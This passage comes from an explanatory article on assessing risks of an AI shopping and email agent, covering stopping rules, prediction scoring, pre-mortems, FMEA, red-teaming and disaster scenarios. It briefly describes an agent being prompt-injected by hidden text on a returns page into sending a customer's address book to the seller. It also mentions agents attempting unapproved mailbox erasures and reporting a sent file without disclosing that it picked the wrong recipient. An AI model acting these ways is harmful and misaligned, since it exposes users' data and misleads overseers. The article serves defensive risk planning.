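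The team should also decide in advance what would make it stop. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses "risk tolerance" for the level of risk an organisation has decided beforehand to accept, and "key risk indicator" for a measurement that gives indirect evidence of the risk. Lovallo advises setting stopping conditions before a project starts because people who have already spent a great deal are tempted to carry on. He would set these conditions only for the three to five most important assumptions.

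Suppose the company starts its four-week trial in February 2027 and plans a full release on 1 March. Its final list might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Risk and owner | Change before release | Stopping rule during the trial | Prediction for 1–28 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted purchase; head of payments | None beyond the existing approval step | Switch off purchases after the fourth case | 20% chance of more than 100 cases |
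| Private file sent to the wrong person; head of privacy | A warning when the recipient is new, which should halve the rate | Switch off attachments after the second case | 20% chance of more than 15 cases |
| Mailbox erased; head of email | A 30-day holding folder | Switch off deletion after the first erasure or the eleventh blocked attempt | 5% chance that any user permanently loses a mailbox |

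A stopping rule can lead a company to stop a trial needlessly or to continue one it should stop. At the assumed rate, the trial should produce 0.8 unwanted purchases on average, and the chance of reaching the limit of four is about 1 per cent, so a needless stop is unlikely. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance of reaching four is about 96 per cent. A limit of one purchase would catch the higher rate even more reliably, but if the assumed rate were correct, it would still stop the trial more than half the time.

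The team also counts near misses, because waiting for an erased mailbox would be a poor rule on its own. If the agent attempts one erasure per 10,000 tasks, the approval step should block about four during the trial. More than ten would be strong evidence that the agent attempts erasures more often than the team believed. However, the team cannot tell from this count whether the approval step is weak. If users approved one attempted erasure in ten instead of one in a hundred, ten times as many mailboxes would be erased with the same number of attempts.

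The company can check its predictions in April. Suppose that by then it has found 90 unwanted purchases, 18 misdirected files and no permanent loss of a mailbox. Only the prediction about files has come true, and the team had given it a 20 per cent chance. The team's Brier score is (0.2² + 0.8² + 0.05²) ÷ 3, or about 0.23, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every prediction a 50 per cent chance. The counts are more informative than the score. The team had expected the warning to reduce misdirected files from 20 to 10, but it seems to have had much less effect, perhaps because users clicked past it.

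Three predictions from one release are too few to judge anyone's foresight, but after ten releases the company would have 30 and could begin to see whether its teams were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Accurate scoring also depends on finding the failures. Huo and colleagues point out that many are visible only in the trajectory, the step-by-step record of what an agent did. For example, an agent may report that it sent a file but not that it chose the wrong Sarah. At a rate of one in 200,000, a random check of 1,000 tasks would almost certainly find nothing, so the company should concentrate on files sent to new recipients and ask the senders whether they meant to send them. These checks require the users' permission because they involve reading private records.

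### How sessions go wrong

A vague list is the easiest failure to spot. McDermott tells participants to go beyond answers such as "budget, time, or management". For an agent, the equivalents would be "security", "hallucination" and "user error", none of which suggests a safeguard. The leader can ask what the agent did, which permission allowed it, who was harmed and when anyone noticed. "Security" might then become "the agent followed instructions hidden on a shop's returns page and sent the customer's address book to the seller", which an engineer could do something about.

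In other sessions people give detailed reasons that have nothing to do with their own work. *Problems with Premortems* found this tendency in individuals, and Klein's examples show it can happen in companies. In the session where one person blamed the chief executive's retirement, another blamed a government agency for changing its policies. Such reasons can be useful, since a project can prepare for a change of policy, but a list made up mostly of criminals, careless customers and unreliable suppliers is a bad sign. McDermott ends by having everyone write for two minutes about what they personally could do to reduce the chance of a fiasco. A team can also require people to follow each outside cause with a sentence explaining why the team's own product let the harm happen.

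Some guides tell teams to discard risks they cannot control. The Alliance for Decision Education gives natural disasters as an example, and the organiser of the health session discouraged votes for the risk that an office might implode. This saves time, but a team building an agent could misuse the advice to dismiss the risk of prompt injection because it cannot control criminals, even though it could still limit what the agent is able to do after reading a hostile page.

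The most serious failure is a session that cannot affect the release because managers have already made up their minds. NWS remarks that teams often carry out ordinary problem analysis with the subtle message that they should not find any showstoppers. A pre-mortem can fail in the same way even if everybody enjoys it. If the release plan a week later has the same launch date, permissions, default settings and tests, and most risks are marked "monitor", the session probably changed nothing. Occasionally a plan is sound, so the team should record why it rejected each change. That record will also show later whether the team accepted a harm or merely deprioritised it.

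A long list can also cause problems if it adds so many confirmation steps that users stop reading them. Before adding a safeguard, the team should estimate how many cases it would prevent and how many harmless tasks it would interrupt. In the example, asking for a second approval before every purchase might prevent ten unwanted purchases a week. If a fifth of all tasks were purchases, it would also interrupt about 200,000 people who wanted what they were buying.

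### When another method is better

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system instead of an imagined disaster. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a bottom-up method that evaluates every component's failures and predicts their effects. Engineers have used it for decades. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a procedure the US Department of Defense published in 1980.

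For the shopping agent, an engineer would list components such as the address book, the payment tool and the mail connection, and ask how each could fail. The address book might return the wrong Sarah, causing the agent to send a private file to a stranger. In a common version of the method, the engineer then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. If this failure scored 7, 3 and 8, the product would be 168, and the team would deal with it before a failure with a product of 60.

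FMEA is the better choice once the design is fairly settled and the team wants to be sure it has not skipped a component. A pre-mortem can't assure them of that, because people write down whatever comes to mind. But FMEA takes much longer, and it can miss harms that occur when every part works as designed. In the plumber case, the browser correctly read the page and the payment tool correctly paid the £400. Causes are also hard to trace in agents because, as Huo and colleagues explain, one early mistake can spread through dozens of later steps. Language models can speed up the work by suggesting failures, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that the models' scores for severity, occurrence and detection are inconsistent, so people still have to check them.

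Red-teaming is better when the team has a working product and wants to know whether a particular attack succeeds. A pre-mortem can suggest that hidden text might make an agent empty a mailbox, but the team has to try the attack to find out whether it does. NWS objects that red teams consist of outsiders and cost too much to bring back repeatedly. Automated attacks have since made repetition cheaper, although somebody still has to decide what to attack. Carpenter and colleagues note that evaluators are still limited by the prompts they devise and the hazards they have thought of.

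Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for any kind of trouble, partly answers this objection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats it as the way to find unknown risks, and gave one company's framework 0 per cent on this measure because it described no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before deployment. A team with enough time can hold the pre-mortem first, give the red team half of the resulting list of harms, and let the testers explore freely for the rest of their time. If they independently find harms from the other half, that is some evidence that the list was realistic.

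The method in *Dark Speculation* suits a harm so large and unusual that neither tests nor past incidents offer much guidance. It is modelled on an American exercise in which insurers must estimate their losses from a terrorist attack that has never happened. In one version, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres to the north-east. Given the amount of explosive and the wind direction, the insurers work out what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

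For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose that separate groups of scenario writers and underwriters work in repeated rounds. The separation matters because people who invent a gripping story may overestimate how likely it is. Each scenario includes the actions that could have prevented the disaster. The writers combine the underwriters' figures with evidence from real events, publish the result and start on another scenario.

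The shopping agent has a risk of this kind that the earlier table doesn't show. An average of one erased mailbox a week could come from 52 separate accidents a year, or from a faulty update that, once in a hundred years, erases 5,200 mailboxes in an afternoon. At £3,000 per mailbox, the expected loss is £156,000 a year in both cases. A small company could probably survive the separate accidents, but the faulty update would cost it £15.6 million at once. A trial on 1 per cent of traffic would be very unlikely to reveal this risk, and a team thinking about individual customers might never consider it.

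The paper gives a formula for how much an analyst underestimates the yearly loss by not considering such a scenario. The average underestimate is (1 − π)λξ, where λ is the expected number of disasters a year, ξ is the average loss from each, and π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of the scenario anyway. For the faulty update, λ is 0.01 and ξ is £15.6 million, so if π is 0.25, the underestimate is £117,000 a year. The formula relies on the underwriters' estimates being right on average, and as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, estimates for an event that has not occurred can't be checked against experience. If underwriters exaggerate every disaster, adding scenarios will make the total less accurate.

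Hiring underwriters would make little sense for unwanted purchases, because a company can count them. A small developer can still separate the roles at almost no cost by having two people write the story of the faulty update and two others, who have not discussed it with them, estimate how likely it is and what it would cost. They may well conclude that the company should never update every customer's agent on the same day.
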